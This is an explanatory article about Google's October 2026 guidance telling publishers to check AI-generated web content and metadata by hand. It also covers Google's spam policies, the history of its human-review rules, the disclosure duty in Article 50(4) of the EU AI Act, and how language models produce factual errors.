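# Google's October 2026 advice to fact-check AI-generated web content by hand

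## How does a page get into Google's results, and which Google documents apply to it?

Google Search is an automated search engine, and many publishers (here, anyone who runs a website, from a newspaper to a shop) depend on it for visitors. Google publishes rules and advice for them, some of which cover AI-generated content, meaning text, images or page data that a generative AI model produces, wholly or in large part. Google can penalize publishers who break its rules, but following its advice is optional, so it helps to know which document a statement comes from.

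### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A page goes through three stages before a searcher sees it, and not every page gets through all of them. In the first, crawling, a program named Googlebot downloads the page. The web has no central register, so Googlebot finds pages mainly by following links from pages it has already visited, and sometimes from a list that the publisher submits. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. Googlebot cannot read pages that require a login, and publishers can instruct it not to crawl others.

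The next step is indexing. Google's software analyses the page's words, images and video, along with some of the labels in its code, and can store the result in a very large database called the index. The software groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It also records signals such as the page's language, the country it is meant for and how usable it is. Google warns in its guide to how Search works that it may not crawl, index or show a page even if the page meets all its published requirements, and it lists low-quality content among the common reasons.

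The last stage, serving, starts when someone types a query. Google searches its index for matching pages and ranks them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors. One factor is the searcher's location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google doesn't accept payment to rank a page higher or crawl it more often, and it sells advertisements separately.

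AI Overviews and AI Mode, the Google Search features that answer a query with AI-written text and links, use the same index. According to a guide for website owners that Google published in May 2026, the model generates a set of related queries, the ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for them, and the model writes its answer from those pages. A page can appear in such an answer only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short text under a result's headline.

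So a publisher cannot buy a place in the unpaid results, and a place near the top is still worth having, though less than it was. The share of searchers who click on the first result has fallen from 27% to 11%, according to March 2026 figures from the search-data firm SISTRIX. PPC Land, a trade news site that reported the figures, attributes the fall to AI features that answer the question on the results page itself. Appearing in those features still mostly depends on ranking well. PPC Land also cites a July 2025 study by the marketing agency Brainlabs, in which 96% of the links in AI Overviews came from websites already in the top ten ordinary results. Google has changed the features since then, so the exact percentage may no longer hold, but the general pattern is plausible given Google's own account of how the features retrieve pages.

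### Metadata, and how publishers write it with AI

Besides the text that visitors read, a page contains metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other software. The example here is an invented shop, Alder Kitchen, and its page for a steel kettle.

- The **title element** is the page's name in its code, here "1.7-litre steel kettle | Alder Kitchen", and Google can use it as the headline of the search result.
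- The **meta description** is a short summary of the page, such as "Steel kettle for gas and induction hobs, with a two-year guarantee", which Google may show as the snippet.
- **Structured data** is a set of machine-readable labels, usually in a shared vocabulary called schema.org, that state facts such as the kettle's price (£42) and its average rating (4.6 stars).
- **Alt text** is a written description of an image, here "Brushed-steel kettle with a black handle on a gas hob", which screen readers speak aloud and search engines use to interpret the picture.

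Google does not always use what the publisher supplies. It can take the headline from another heading on the page, and it draws most snippets from the page's main text. Structured data is optional, but valid labels make a page eligible for what Google calls rich results, such as a listing with review stars under the headline. For Alder Kitchen, a searcher could see the 4.6 rating before opening the page.

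A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) describes publishers using such models for articles, product descriptions, page titles and image descriptions. A shop with thousands of products can use a model to generate a title element, a meta description, structured data and alt text for every item in its catalogue.

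### Which Google statements are rules and which are advice

Google keeps its written material for publishers on a site called Search Central. The menu there gives a first clue to what is binding. Google files its spam policies under "Search Essentials", next to the technical requirements. Its guidance on generative AI sits under "SEO fundamentals", among the starter guides. (SEO, search engine optimisation, is the work of making pages easier to find in search.)

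Google's **spam policies** are rules against techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. They now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers. Banned practices include showing search engines a different page from the one visitors get, hiding text from readers, buying links to raise a page's rank, and scaled content abuse, which is the mass production of pages with little value to users. A site that breaks a policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. One that keeps trying to get around the policies can also lose its eligibility for features such as Top Stories. Google reserves the right to act against spam that the policies don't list.

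Google applies one of these rules, the site reputation policy, differently in the European Economic Area. The policy covers outside content that a well-ranked site hosts mainly so that the content can benefit from the site's standing. In the EEA, Google may only treat that part of the site as separate and let it rank on its own merits, whereas elsewhere it may penalise the pages.

**Guidance pages** are advice and are mostly worded that way. In the pre-October 2026 version of its generative AI page, Google told publishers that they "might find value" in certain other documents and asked them to "consider" explaining to readers how they had made their content. The May 2026 guide on AI features ends with a reminder that nobody needs to do everything in it and that many pages do well without deliberate optimisation.

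Guidance pages do mention some binding rules. The generative AI page warns that mass-produced pages may violate the policy on scaled content abuse. It also points shops to the requirements of Merchant Center, Google's service for product listings, where AI-generated images must carry a tag identifying them as AI-generated. A publisher who ignores those passages risks a penalty under the spam policy or the Merchant Center rules, which would apply even without the guidance page.

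Google also edits and moves its guidance often. In late November 2026 it opened a hub that collects information on its ranking systems, notices and feedback routes (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents*). About a week later it merged one of its AI pages into the May guide and added a line advising publishers to check their pages for factual errors. Google said the purpose was to help AI answers represent a page accurately when they link to it (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*). The advice applies to all pages, whether people or AI wrote them.

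**Quality rater guidelines** are the manual for the roughly 16,000 contract workers Google pays to score search results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*). Google describes a typical task as comparing two sets of results for the same query, one from the current version of Search and one from a version under test, and judging how well the pages in each set answer the query. The scores do not directly affect where any page appears.

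The raters' scores may still affect rankings indirectly. Rijo reports that Google uses the scores to train and test its ranking systems, so the kinds of pages that raters mark down may well rank lower later, when the systems change. John Mueller of Google's Search Relations team wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are insightful but "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable, which reported his remark, added that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Publishers who use AI have a particular reason to read the guidelines, because one section covers scaled content abuse and another covers pages made with little effort, originality or added value.

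**Remarks by staff** have the least formal standing. Mueller made his in a public post, where anyone can check the wording. Much of what Google employees say at conferences reaches the public only through attendees' notes, which can omit a qualification or present one speaker's opinion as company policy. Remarks can still show how the written guidance might change. Gary Illyes said that AI content should be "human curated", meaning that someone with editorial oversight had confirmed that it was correct; Search Engine Journal called this a loose summary of Google's policy. *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that when Google rewrote its generative AI guidance in October 2026, it said it was aligning the page with the presentations it gives at developer events.

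### Core updates, spam updates and manual actions

A page can lose its place in the results without breaking any rule. Several times a year, Google announces a **core update**, a broad change to how it ranks pages that doesn't target particular sites. Google compares this to updating a 2019 list of twenty favourite restaurants. New places have opened since, and some old ones have turned out better than expected, so a restaurant that drops off the list has not necessarily become bad. Improving the page may help it recover, but Google's systems may take months to register the improvement.

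A **spam update** is an announced improvement to Google's automatic spam-detection systems, including SpamBrain, which uses machine learning. These systems run all the time, so a site can drop in the rankings because of them even without an update. Google advises owners who see a change after a spam update to read its spam policies and correct any violations. The site may then recover once the systems detect, over a period of months, that it complies. But if a site ranked well because of spammy links and an update cancels their effect, cleaning up the links won't restore that advantage.

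A **manual action** is a penalty that a Google employee applies after reviewing a site and finding a breach. According to PPC Land, automated systems handle most enforcement without notifying the owner, and people step in when the manipulation is too new or context-dependent for software to judge confidently. The owner gets a message in Search Console, Google's dashboard for people who run websites, and can fix the problem and request a review, which usually takes days or weeks. Google's *Manual actions report* warns that fixing only some of the affected pages will not get a site partly restored to the results. Manual actions also cover misleading structured data. If Alder Kitchen's labels gave its kettle a rating that appeared nowhere on the visible page, a reviewer could act on that alone.

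If a site's traffic has dropped, a manual action is easy for the owner to identify because Google sends a message about it. Otherwise, the main evidence is timing. Google publishes the start and end dates of its core updates. It recommends waiting at least a full week after an update ends, then comparing that week with a week before the update began. Google sees no need for drastic action over a drop from second place to fourth, while a drop from fourth to twenty-ninth deserves a closer look. Dates alone cannot establish the cause, because Google also makes smaller core updates that it does not announce, and a competitor may have published something better that week. Claims that a particular update "hit" a particular kind of site call for the same caution.

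On 1 October 2026 Google revised its guidance page on generative AI to tell publishers that it is "critical" to fact-check AI-generated content, including metadata, by hand before publishing it. At an event in Barcelona that week, Google staff said the company uses AI to catch more of the growing volume of spam.

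## What did Google change on 1 October 2026?

Google added three sentences to its guidance page on generative AI and reworded an existing one. All the changes are in the section headed "Focus on accuracy, quality, and relevance", which grew from three sentences to six. Google first published the page on 21 May 2025, according to *Latest documentation updates*, its changelog for Search Central. Schwartz dates the page's previous revision to October 2025.

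### The old and new wording

The table compares the section's old and new wording sentence by sentence. The old wording is Google's text from before the edit, and the new wording is as Rijo and Schwartz quoted or described it.

| Sentence | Before 1 October 2026 | From 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Focus on accuracy, quality and relevance, especially when generating content automatically | Unchanged |
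| 2 | None | Generative models predict likely words and don't retrieve facts |
| 3 | None | Their output may therefore contain inaccuracies |
| 4 | None | It is "critical" to check all AI-generated content by hand before publishing |
| 5 | The focus on accuracy, quality and relevance includes metadata | The check by hand includes metadata |
| 6 | Structured data should also follow Google's guidelines and pass validation | Unchanged |

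The opening sentence is a general request that also covers pages written by people. In it, Google sets a goal but doesn't suggest how to reach it.

In the first two new sentences, Google explains why AI text needs extra care. It writes that generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words" from their training data, so their output "may contain inaccuracies (also known as hallucinations)". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, if Alder Kitchen asks a model to describe its 1.7-litre kettle but forgets to supply the specifications, the model may write that the kettle holds 1.5 litres, because many kettles do. That sentence will read as smoothly as a correct one. Google gives no figure for how often such errors occur.

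Rijo points out that this description fits a model used without search better than it fits AI Overviews or AI Mode, where the model writes from pages Google has just retrieved. Some writing tools for publishers also retrieve sources first, but the new advice still covers their output because Google makes no exception for them.

In the third new sentence, Google calls it "critical to manually factcheck and review" everything that AI has generated before it goes online, to make sure that it is accurate and can be trusted. The old text had no such advice. Rijo reports that, according to Search Engine Roundtable, Google rarely uses the word "critical" in its help pages on search.

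However, Google doesn't say who should do the checking, which sources they should check against or how thorough they need to be. It also doesn't define how much of a text a model must have written for the text to count as AI-generated. If an employee of Alder Kitchen writes a product description and has a model shorten it, the shop has to decide whether the advice applies. It is safer to assume that it does, since a model can introduce an error while shortening a text.

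The reworded sentence concerns metadata. The old version already listed title elements, meta descriptions, structured data and alt text, and noted that they can appear in search results. But the list came directly after the opening sentence, so it extended only the general focus on accuracy, quality and relevance to metadata. It now follows the sentence on checking, and the new wording extends that check to metadata. Rijo counts this as one changed phrase, but for a large shop it could mean more work than the three new sentences together. If Alder Kitchen sold 2,000 products and had a model write all four kinds of metadata for each, someone would have to check 8,000 items before publication.

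### What Google left alone

Google still opens the page by describing generative AI as useful for researching a topic and for adding structure to original content. Calling it useful for research is slightly at odds with the new statement that models don't retrieve facts, since research consists largely of finding facts. A publisher can follow both pieces of advice by treating a model's answers as leads to verify.

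Google also left its warning about scaled content abuse unchanged. The policy is still about whether mass-produced pages add value for users, and Google did not add accuracy as a test in October. A site could therefore check every fact on ten thousand AI-written pages and still violate the policy if the pages added no value for users.

Google also did not strengthen its advice about telling readers that a model wrote the text. The page still presents this as something to "consider", while it now describes checking AI text before publication as "critical".

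Google has since given similar advice in milder terms. Around the start of December 2026, it added a line on factual errors to its guide on AI features, asking publishers to check their pages and update them "when information changes", as Schwartz quotes it. The line doesn't include the words "critical" or "manually", and it is more about keeping existing pages current than about checking new ones.

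### The stated reason, and the event in Barcelona

In the changelog, Google explained that it wanted its documentation "in sync with our presentations we use at our developer events". Its staff were already giving advice in their talks that was missing from the page, which fits Gary Illyes's earlier remark that AI content should be "human curated". Schwartz quotes Google's explanation but adds that Google made the change because AI-generated content tends to hallucinate. Google does give hallucination as a reason to check AI text, but it didn't give that as its reason for editing the page.

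One of those developer events, Search Central Live Deep Dive Europe 2026, was under way at the time, running in Barcelona from 30 September to 2 October. Google's July announcement, *Search Central Deep Dive Europe 2026* (2026), described it as closer to a course of study than to an industry conference. The programme followed the stages by which a page reaches the search results, with crawling on the first day, indexing on the second, and serving and ranking on the third. Each day was to end with a long question-and-answer session. Attendance was free, but people had to apply by 5 September, and Google gave priority to applicants based in Europe. Attendees could also propose seven-minute talks.

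Duy Nguyen, a search quality analyst who helps lead Google's anti-spam teams, gave a talk on quality. The consultant Nacho Mascort was in the audience and photographed the slides, so the wording is better documented than most conference remarks. As Mascort (2026), in *Quality at Google*, reports, Nguyen defined quality by how far "a human being put effort, originality, talent, skill, and accuracy" into making something. He then took effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy one at a time as the "four pillars" of quality. (Staff also spoke in Barcelona about using AI to catch spam, which Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*, reported from another attendee's recap.)

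Mascort understood the talk to mean that Google judges quality in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the content. The words "a human being" don't rule out AI-written pages if effort includes the work people do around a tool. Mascort gives examples from the quality rater guidelines. Translating a poem by hand is direct effort, and building a machine translation service is indirect effort. Running free content through a translator to make thousands of unsupervised pages doesn't count as effort. By this reading, a publisher who uses AI can still do well on effort, provided that people do a substantial share of the work. Mascort suggests that owners of large sites ask how many of their pages come from a data feed and a language model without human review.

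The definition was not new either. Mascort identifies it as a shortened version of section 3.2 of the rater guidelines, which covers the quality of a page's main content.

### The edit to the people-first page

Google also revised its page "Creating helpful, reliable, people-first content" at about the same time. The page gives general advice on making content of every kind for readers rather than search engines. The additions are much longer than those on the AI page and closely match Nguyen's talk.

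In the new material, Google calls the quality of the main content one of the "most critical factors" in assessing a page. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*, remarked on the return of the word "critical". Google defines main content as whatever directly helps a page achieve its purpose. This includes text, images, video, working features such as calculators, and visible titles and headings. It can also include customer reviews and details that readers must click a tab to see. On Alder Kitchen's kettle page, the description, the photograph and the specifications behind a tab would all count.

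Google then lists the four attributes that it trains quality raters to look for in main content:

- **Effort** is the amount of human work that went into the content or into "the systems powering it". Google's examples of high effort include original analysis and a custom interactive map for a game.
- **Originality** means information or perspectives that other websites don't already offer.
- **Talent or skill** is whatever it takes to give visitors a satisfying experience, such as clear writing or a tool that works. Formal expertise is often unnecessary. Google's example is a person who shares a new way of clearing snow from a driveway.
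- **Accuracy** means that informational pages should be factually correct. Google singles out topics that could seriously affect people's lives or well-being.

Under effort, Google also says it sees hardly any effort in text that a publisher has AI produce in bulk "without manual oversight or curation", even if the text credits other sources. On the AI page, Google wants someone to catch the errors, but on the people-first page it treats the absence of human oversight as itself a sign of low quality. A batch of unsupervised AI articles could therefore score badly on effort even if every fact were correct.

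Google also added a warning about invented authors. The SEO consultant Marie Haynes (2026) says in *Google changed their helpful content guidelines to emphasize good "Main Content"* that Google treats fake personas, fabricated biographies and misleading bylines as signs of low quality. *Google Adds Fake Author Warning To Helpful Content Guidance* (Southern, 2026) notes that the rater guidelines already described this kind of deception. Much of the new material repeats for publishers advice that Google had already written for its raters.

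Coverage dates this second edit to either 1 or 2 October, but 1 October is the better-supported date for both edits. The AI page is stamped 1 October, and Schwartz wrote early on the morning of 2 October, New York time, that Google had updated both pages on the same day. Mascort also gives 1 October. The later date probably comes from when the articles were published, since Haynes and Southern both published theirs on 2 October. Rijo found that the AI page was the only one in Google's changelog for 1 October, but the missing entry is weak evidence against that date for the second edit. Google presents the changelog as a list of major updates, and it also has no entry for the October 2025 revision of the AI page.

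### The headlines, and the ranking change Google did not announce

News of the AI page spread within hours. Search Engine Journal published Southern's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (2026) just after 8 p.m. New York time on 1 October, and Search Engine Roundtable followed seven minutes later. Rijo's headline the next day also used "tells". The advertising trade publication MediaPost used a softer verb in *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026).

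"Urges" is closer to what Google wrote. Google calls the check critical but doesn't write that publishers must carry it out, and it names no penalty for skipping it. Elsewhere on the same page it does use "must", for the Merchant Center rule that AI-generated product images carry an identifying tag. "Tells" is fair enough for readers who know that the page contains advice. Someone who sees only the headline could easily take it for a new rule. (Whether skipping the check can cost a site anything in practice is a separate matter.)

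Google did not announce any change to its ranking systems with the edit, as Rijo notes. It has sometimes announced such changes alongside edits to its documentation. In June 2025 it revised its advice for sites with explicit content and said in the same changelog entry that it was updating its ranking algorithms. The update would affect sites more if they hosted explicit videos but prevented Googlebot from fetching the files. In February 2026 it expanded its advice on Discover, its feed of suggested articles, and explained that it was rolling out a core update there. For other edits, Google has stated that the entry was a "docs-only change, no change in behavior". In October 2026 it said the edit was meant to match its presentations, which suggests that only the wording changed. That isn't conclusive, because Google also adjusts its ranking systems without announcing it.

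Some SEO specialists nevertheless expected the rankings to change accordingly. Lily Ray (2026) argued in *Prediction* on 7 October that Google was naming what it would target next, including mass-produced AI content and fake authors. Haynes also expected a significant core update, according to the summary of her article when Search Engine Journal republished it on 6 October. She argues that because raters' scores help train the ranking systems, the people-first page is in effect a list of what Google wants those systems to reward.

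Mascort gives another hint that Google may measure effort automatically. Internal Google documentation that leaked in May 2024 describes an attribute called "contentEffort" as a language model's estimate of the effort behind an article. Mascort acknowledges that he inferred the link between this attribute and the effort mentioned in Nguyen's talk.

The October edits are poor evidence that a change was coming, even if Haynes is right about how Google trains its systems. The rater guidelines already covered the main-content attributes and fake authors, so systems trained on raters' scores could have been learning to reward and penalise the same things well before Google described them to publishers.

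## Must a site check its AI text by hand, and what happens if it does not?

Google's sentence of 1 October 2026 advises sites to check AI text by hand but does not require it, and Google has published no penalty for ignoring the advice. An unchecked page can still do badly in Search if its errors make it less reliable. A site can also break a Google spam policy by mass-producing pages that help nobody, even if someone read them first. Since August 2026, European Union law has required publishers to label some AI-written texts unless a person has reviewed them.

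Google's spam rules once required human review of machine-translated text. Google dropped that requirement as it moved from judging how publishers made their pages to judging how valuable the pages were.

### How human review dropped out of the spam rules

Google's older rule banned "automatically generated content", including machine translation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Using Google Translate Can Be Against Google's Webmaster Guidelines* quotes an early warning from John Mueller that publishing a translation tool's raw output could break the rule. He strongly recommended having someone correct it first. In October 2013, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's examples of banned content included text that a tool had translated "without human review or curation before publishing".

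That wording is close to the October 2026 advice, but it had more force. In 2013, unreviewed translations were on a list of spam practices, and Mueller told one site owner to keep such pages out of Google's index.

Google then relaxed its position in steps. In October 2019 Mueller said he didn't think automatic translation would lead to a manual action, although a bad translation was still bad content. Search Engine Roundtable reported that he suggested keeping translated pages out of the index until local users had reviewed them. In April 2022 Google narrowed the ban in its main guidelines to automatic content "intended to manipulate search rankings". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Says Automatically Generated Content Against Guidelines* (2022), a more detailed Google page had included that condition for a couple of years. Google kept the example about unreviewed translations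 for a while longer, and Search Engine Journal quoted it from the later spam policies.

In February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Google (2023) said in a blog post that it would reward original, high-quality content however publishers produced it. Google noted that people had worried about mass-produced human writing about ten years earlier, but nobody would have thought it reasonable to ban human writing in response. It added that automation had long produced useful sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts. Google also said that AI text would get no advantage. "It's just content", it wrote, and it might do well if it was useful and original. Google did not ask publishers in the post to have a person check the text.

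In March 2024, Google replaced its policy on automatically generated content with one on scaled content abuse, which applies when the main purpose of the pages is to manipulate rankings. Google explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that it could no longer always tell whether low-quality pages came purely from automation. The new policy therefore covers pages made by software, by people or by both together. Google doesn't need to establish that a machine wrote the pages, so showing that people wrote them doesn't help a site owner accused of spam.

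The current policy has no line about unreviewed translations. It mentions translation only as one way of reworking other people's content into many pages of little value. In June 2025 Google deleted its advice to block automatically translated pages from crawling, saying this aligned the documentation with the 2024 policy. Google had been answering questions about Reddit, whose AI-translated pages were ranking well. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI* (2025), Google said its policies "do not strictly define" AI-translated content as spam. So by mid-2025 a site could publish unreviewed machine translations of its own pages without breaking the spam policies, as long as the translations were useful.

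### How it came back as advice

While Google was dropping mentions of human review from its spam policies, it gave its quality raters more instructions about AI. The term "generative AI" first appeared in the rater guidelines in January 2025, with 14 mentions according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2025). Google described generative AI as a helpful tool that people can also misuse. Google updated the guidelines again in September 2025 and called the update minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

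Section 4.6.5 of the September edition, one of the two sections that matter most for AI text, covers scaled content abuse. Google (2025) says there that spammy websites are often defined by an abundance of low-effort or unoriginal content with "no editing or manual curation". Raters should give such content the Lowest grade if they strongly suspect scaled content abuse after looking at several pages on the site, even if they don't know whether a model wrote the pages.

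Section 4.6.6 can apply to a single page. A page gets the Lowest grade if almost all of its main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated, with little to no effort, originality or added value. But using AI doesn't alone determine the grade. Google's example of good use is original artwork that someone put a lot of effort into making with AI tools. Paraphrase can also be valuable, such as when an expert restates a government policy in plain language.

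The May 2025 guidance page referred publishers to these two sections. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Docs On Using AI Generative Content & AI Search Features* (2025) found nothing really new in the page.

In a 2025 interview with the search specialist Kenichi Suzuki, Gary Illyes said that AI content should be "human curated". The transcript in Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms That AI-Generated Content Should Be Human Reviewed* shows that Suzuki had asked about models learning from AI-written web pages, not about ranking. Illyes answered that such pages were fine for training if their quality was high, which "typically nowadays requires that the human reviews the generated content". He worried most about inaccurate pages, because a model trained on them could pick up false information. He also said he did not expect Google to change its guidance on human review any time soon,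 but Google changed it the following year.

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules but applied the existing ones, including the policy on scaled content abuse, to these features. A publisher who mass-produces pages to get Google's AI to recommend its product now risks the same consequences as one who does so to rank higher in ordinary search results. The extension concerns attempts to manipulate AI answers, so it shouldn't affect a publisher whose honest mistake appears in one.

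### Three cases under the current rules

Suppose Alder Kitchen publishes one AI-written article on removing limescale. Nobody checks it, and it recommends ten times too much citric acid.

No spam policy fits this case. Scaled content abuse involves many pages, and Google's rules on fraud concern people who intentionally display false information about a business or service. If the error were in the page's structured data, Google could act under its separate rules on misleading labels. The article might still rank lower than a correct one. In the 2023 post, Google said its systems are meant to show reliable information and give reliability more weight on topics such as health and finance. A wrong dose of medicine is therefore more likely to lower a page's ranking than a wrong dose of descaler. Google doesn't publish how much a single error affects ranking, and its systems may not detect this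 one.

The rater guidelines include a much worse example, an article about the praying mantis. Partway through, the text calls the animals "praying mollies" and then "praying mollusks", and it says that poisonous snakes don't exist. Google tells raters that software probably wrote the article and that nobody edited it, but it bases the Lowest grade on the errors, "no matter how this content was created". One wrong quantity in an otherwise sound article is much less serious, and a rater's grade doesn't directly change a page's position in search results.

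Suppose the shop has a model write 10,000 pages titled "Best kettle in [town]". They all give the same advice in slightly different words, and the shop publishes them unread. This closely matches Google's first example of scaled content abuse: using generative AI "to generate many pages without adding value for users". If the pages exist mainly to send visitors to the shop's order form, they may also break the policy on doorway pages. Google can demote the pages or remove them from its results, either automatically or through a manual action.

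The definition depends on the publisher's main purpose. Google cannot observe this directly, so it presumably infers it from the pages, much as it asks its raters to do. Proofreading would not help Alder Kitchen, because nobody in any of the 10,000 towns needs a separate page. Google advises sites with such content to exclude it from Search. Moving the pages to a new subdomain to continue the practice would count as circumventing the policy, and Google could then remove more of the site.

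In the third case, the shop also has 10,000 AI-written pages, but each covers a different spare part. Employees have measured every part and tested which kettles it fits. A model turns their notes into readable text, and someone checks it against the notes before it goes online. Google sets no limit on the number of pages a site may publish, so this shouldn't be scaled content abuse. The pages contain information that a customer with a broken lid wants, but they have no guaranteed place in the search results, and a competitor with better photographs may outrank them.

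These pages are valuable mainly for their measurements. If Alder Kitchen skipped the final comparison and the model happened to copy every figure correctly, the shop would have ignored Google's advice without breaking the spam policy. But it would have taken a large risk, because a model that confused millimetres with centimetres on thousands of pages could make them useless to customers, and the pages might then break the policy.

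Editorial oversight counts directly under one Google rule, the site reputation policy, which covers outside content on a well-ranked site. Google employees who review a case consider whether the host site contributed enough input or oversight for the content to be part of the site. Google says it is unlikely to act against a news site whose freelancer writes original cooking articles under the site's clear editorial responsibility. It would probably act against a business publication that hosts an unsigned, copied article promoting a marketplace for CBD oil. Because the policy is about who controls the content, a publisher doesn't fall under it just by using an AI tool to write its own pages.

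### Does the October sentence change anything?

Rijo stresses that Google now says in writing that a person is expected to review AI output before it is published. There are good reasons to take this seriously. Before October, Google's guidance page on generative AI did not say that a person should check the text. Illyes had said so in an interview, while also suggesting that the guidance would not change. Now an employee who wants time for checking can show the page to a manager, and a client who finds invented specifications on its website can ask why its marketing agency ignored Google's advice. The new sentence also fits the rater guidelines' remark about manual curation and the recent warning on Google's people-first page about bulk AI text without oversight.

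There is also a good case that the edit does not change how Google judges a site. Google left its spam policies as they were, announced no ranking change and was already asking for accuracy. More fundamentally, Google sees only the finished page. It can try to estimate how accurate the page is or how much effort went into it, but it cannot observe whether anyone checked it. If a shop publishes a correct AI-written description unread, Googlebot downloads the same text as it would if an editor had checked every word.

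On present evidence, the second reading is right about ranking, but publishers still take a risk if they skip the check. It is often obvious from a text that nobody read it before publication. The rater guidelines mention pages that still contain the phrase "As an AI language model", left over from the tool's reply, which anyone who had read the page would have deleted. A wrong measurement can also mislead customers long before Google's systems react to it, if they ever do.

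### Why a "human reviewed" label earns no ranking

Search Engine Journal, in its report on the Illyes interview, warned publishers against taking his remarks as advice to state on the page that someone has checked the text. Illyes was describing work that publishers should do before publication. Search Engine Journal called wording on the page "not a trustworthy signal", and Google has no practical way to verify it. A site with 10,000 unread pages could add "reviewed by our editors" to all of them by changing one template, and if the label improved rankings, spammers would be among the first to use it.

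Inventing a reviewer would be worse than naming none. The warning Southern reported in October was about fabricated author profiles, but a made-up expert who supposedly approved an article deceives readers in much the same way.

Google's advice on telling readers about AI is separate from ranking. In the 2023 post, Google suggested a disclosure where readers might reasonably wonder "How was this created?" and an accurate byline where they might wonder who wrote the text. It said publishers that appear in Google News should use bylines. It also said that listing an AI as the author was probably not the best way to make the AI's role clear.

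A disclosure doesn't excuse poor content either. For example, the rater guidelines give the Lowest grade to an article for parents about switching babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site presents itself as a source of information for families, but it warns in its terms of use that AI may have partly written some articles, that they may contain errors and that they are meant for AI enthusiasts. Google treats this as deception, and the disclaimer is part of the evidence. A clear note at the top of the article would have been more honest, but parents would still have had no good reason to rely on the advice.

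### Where human review has legal effect

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does attach a consequence to human review. Article 50(4) applies to organisations that use AI to generate or alter text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. The duty falls away if two conditions are both met. The text must have "undergone a process of human review or editorial control", and a person or company must hold "editorial responsibility for the publication of the content", in the words of the Act that Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes. (There is also an exception for certain uses in law enforcement.)

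A local news site in Ireland might use a model to write a report on the council's budget. The law requires the site to tell readers clearly that the report is AI-generated, no later than when they first see it, unless an editor reviews the report and the company takes editorial responsibility for it. Google advises the site to check the report even if it labels the report as AI-generated.

How much text this covers depends on what counts as a matter of public interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the European Commission interprets the term broadly in its draft guidelines, to include health, the environment, consumer protection and socially relevant economic or cultural developments. An AI-written article warning that a type of kettle can catch fire could well qualify, though a listing for a kettle probably would not.

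The draft guidelines interpreted the exemption for reviewed text narrowly. Gibson (2026), in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect*, describes the review that earns the exemption as "substantive", so a quick check for typing errors is unlikely to be enough. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 20 July 2026, and lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that they may make an exemption narrower than Article 50 alone suggests. However, the guidelines are not binding. Companies can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing is voluntary and that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

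The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, caused some confusion when it came into force six days earlier, because it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027. It left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Publishers got no extra time to label their texts. The only extension under Article 50 was for companies that supply generative AI systems and must make their output detectable by software. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), these companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August.

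National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 in most cases, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces it for the systems it supervises. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A publisher that skips the review but labels the text correctly has not breached Article 50(4), even if the text contains errors.

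## Why do language models get facts wrong, and how often?

Google advises checking AI-generated content by hand because, it says, generative models "don't retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words". That fairly describes a model that writes from its training alone, but not the many tools that now search the web first. It also doesn't explain why the same method gets some facts right almost every time and others wrong. In tests from 2025 and 2026, error rates ranged from about 4% to 75%, depending on the model, the questions and what the testers counted as an error.

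### How prediction produces a false sentence

In the first stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, software works through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. When the model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and the calculation starts again. Google's help page *Learn about generative AI* gives the example "Harry [blank]", where the next word might be "Styles" or "Potter".

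If Alder Kitchen doesn't tell the model that its kettle holds 1.7 litres, the model might write a sentence about the kettle's capacity as follows. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Likeliest next fragments |
|---|---|
| The kettle holds | "1." (80%), "up" (12%), "enough" (5%) |
| The kettle holds 1. | "5" (45%), "7" (40%), "8" (8%) |
| The kettle holds 1.5 | "litres" (97%), "L" (2%) |

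Multiplying the steps gives the false sentence, "The kettle holds 1.5 litres", a probability of about 35% (0.80 × 0.45 × 0.97). The true sentence, with 1.7, has a probability of about 31% if "litres" is as likely after 1.7 as after 1.5. Even if the true sentence were more likely, the shop would still get the wrong capacity some of the time, because the software doesn't always pick the most likely fragment.

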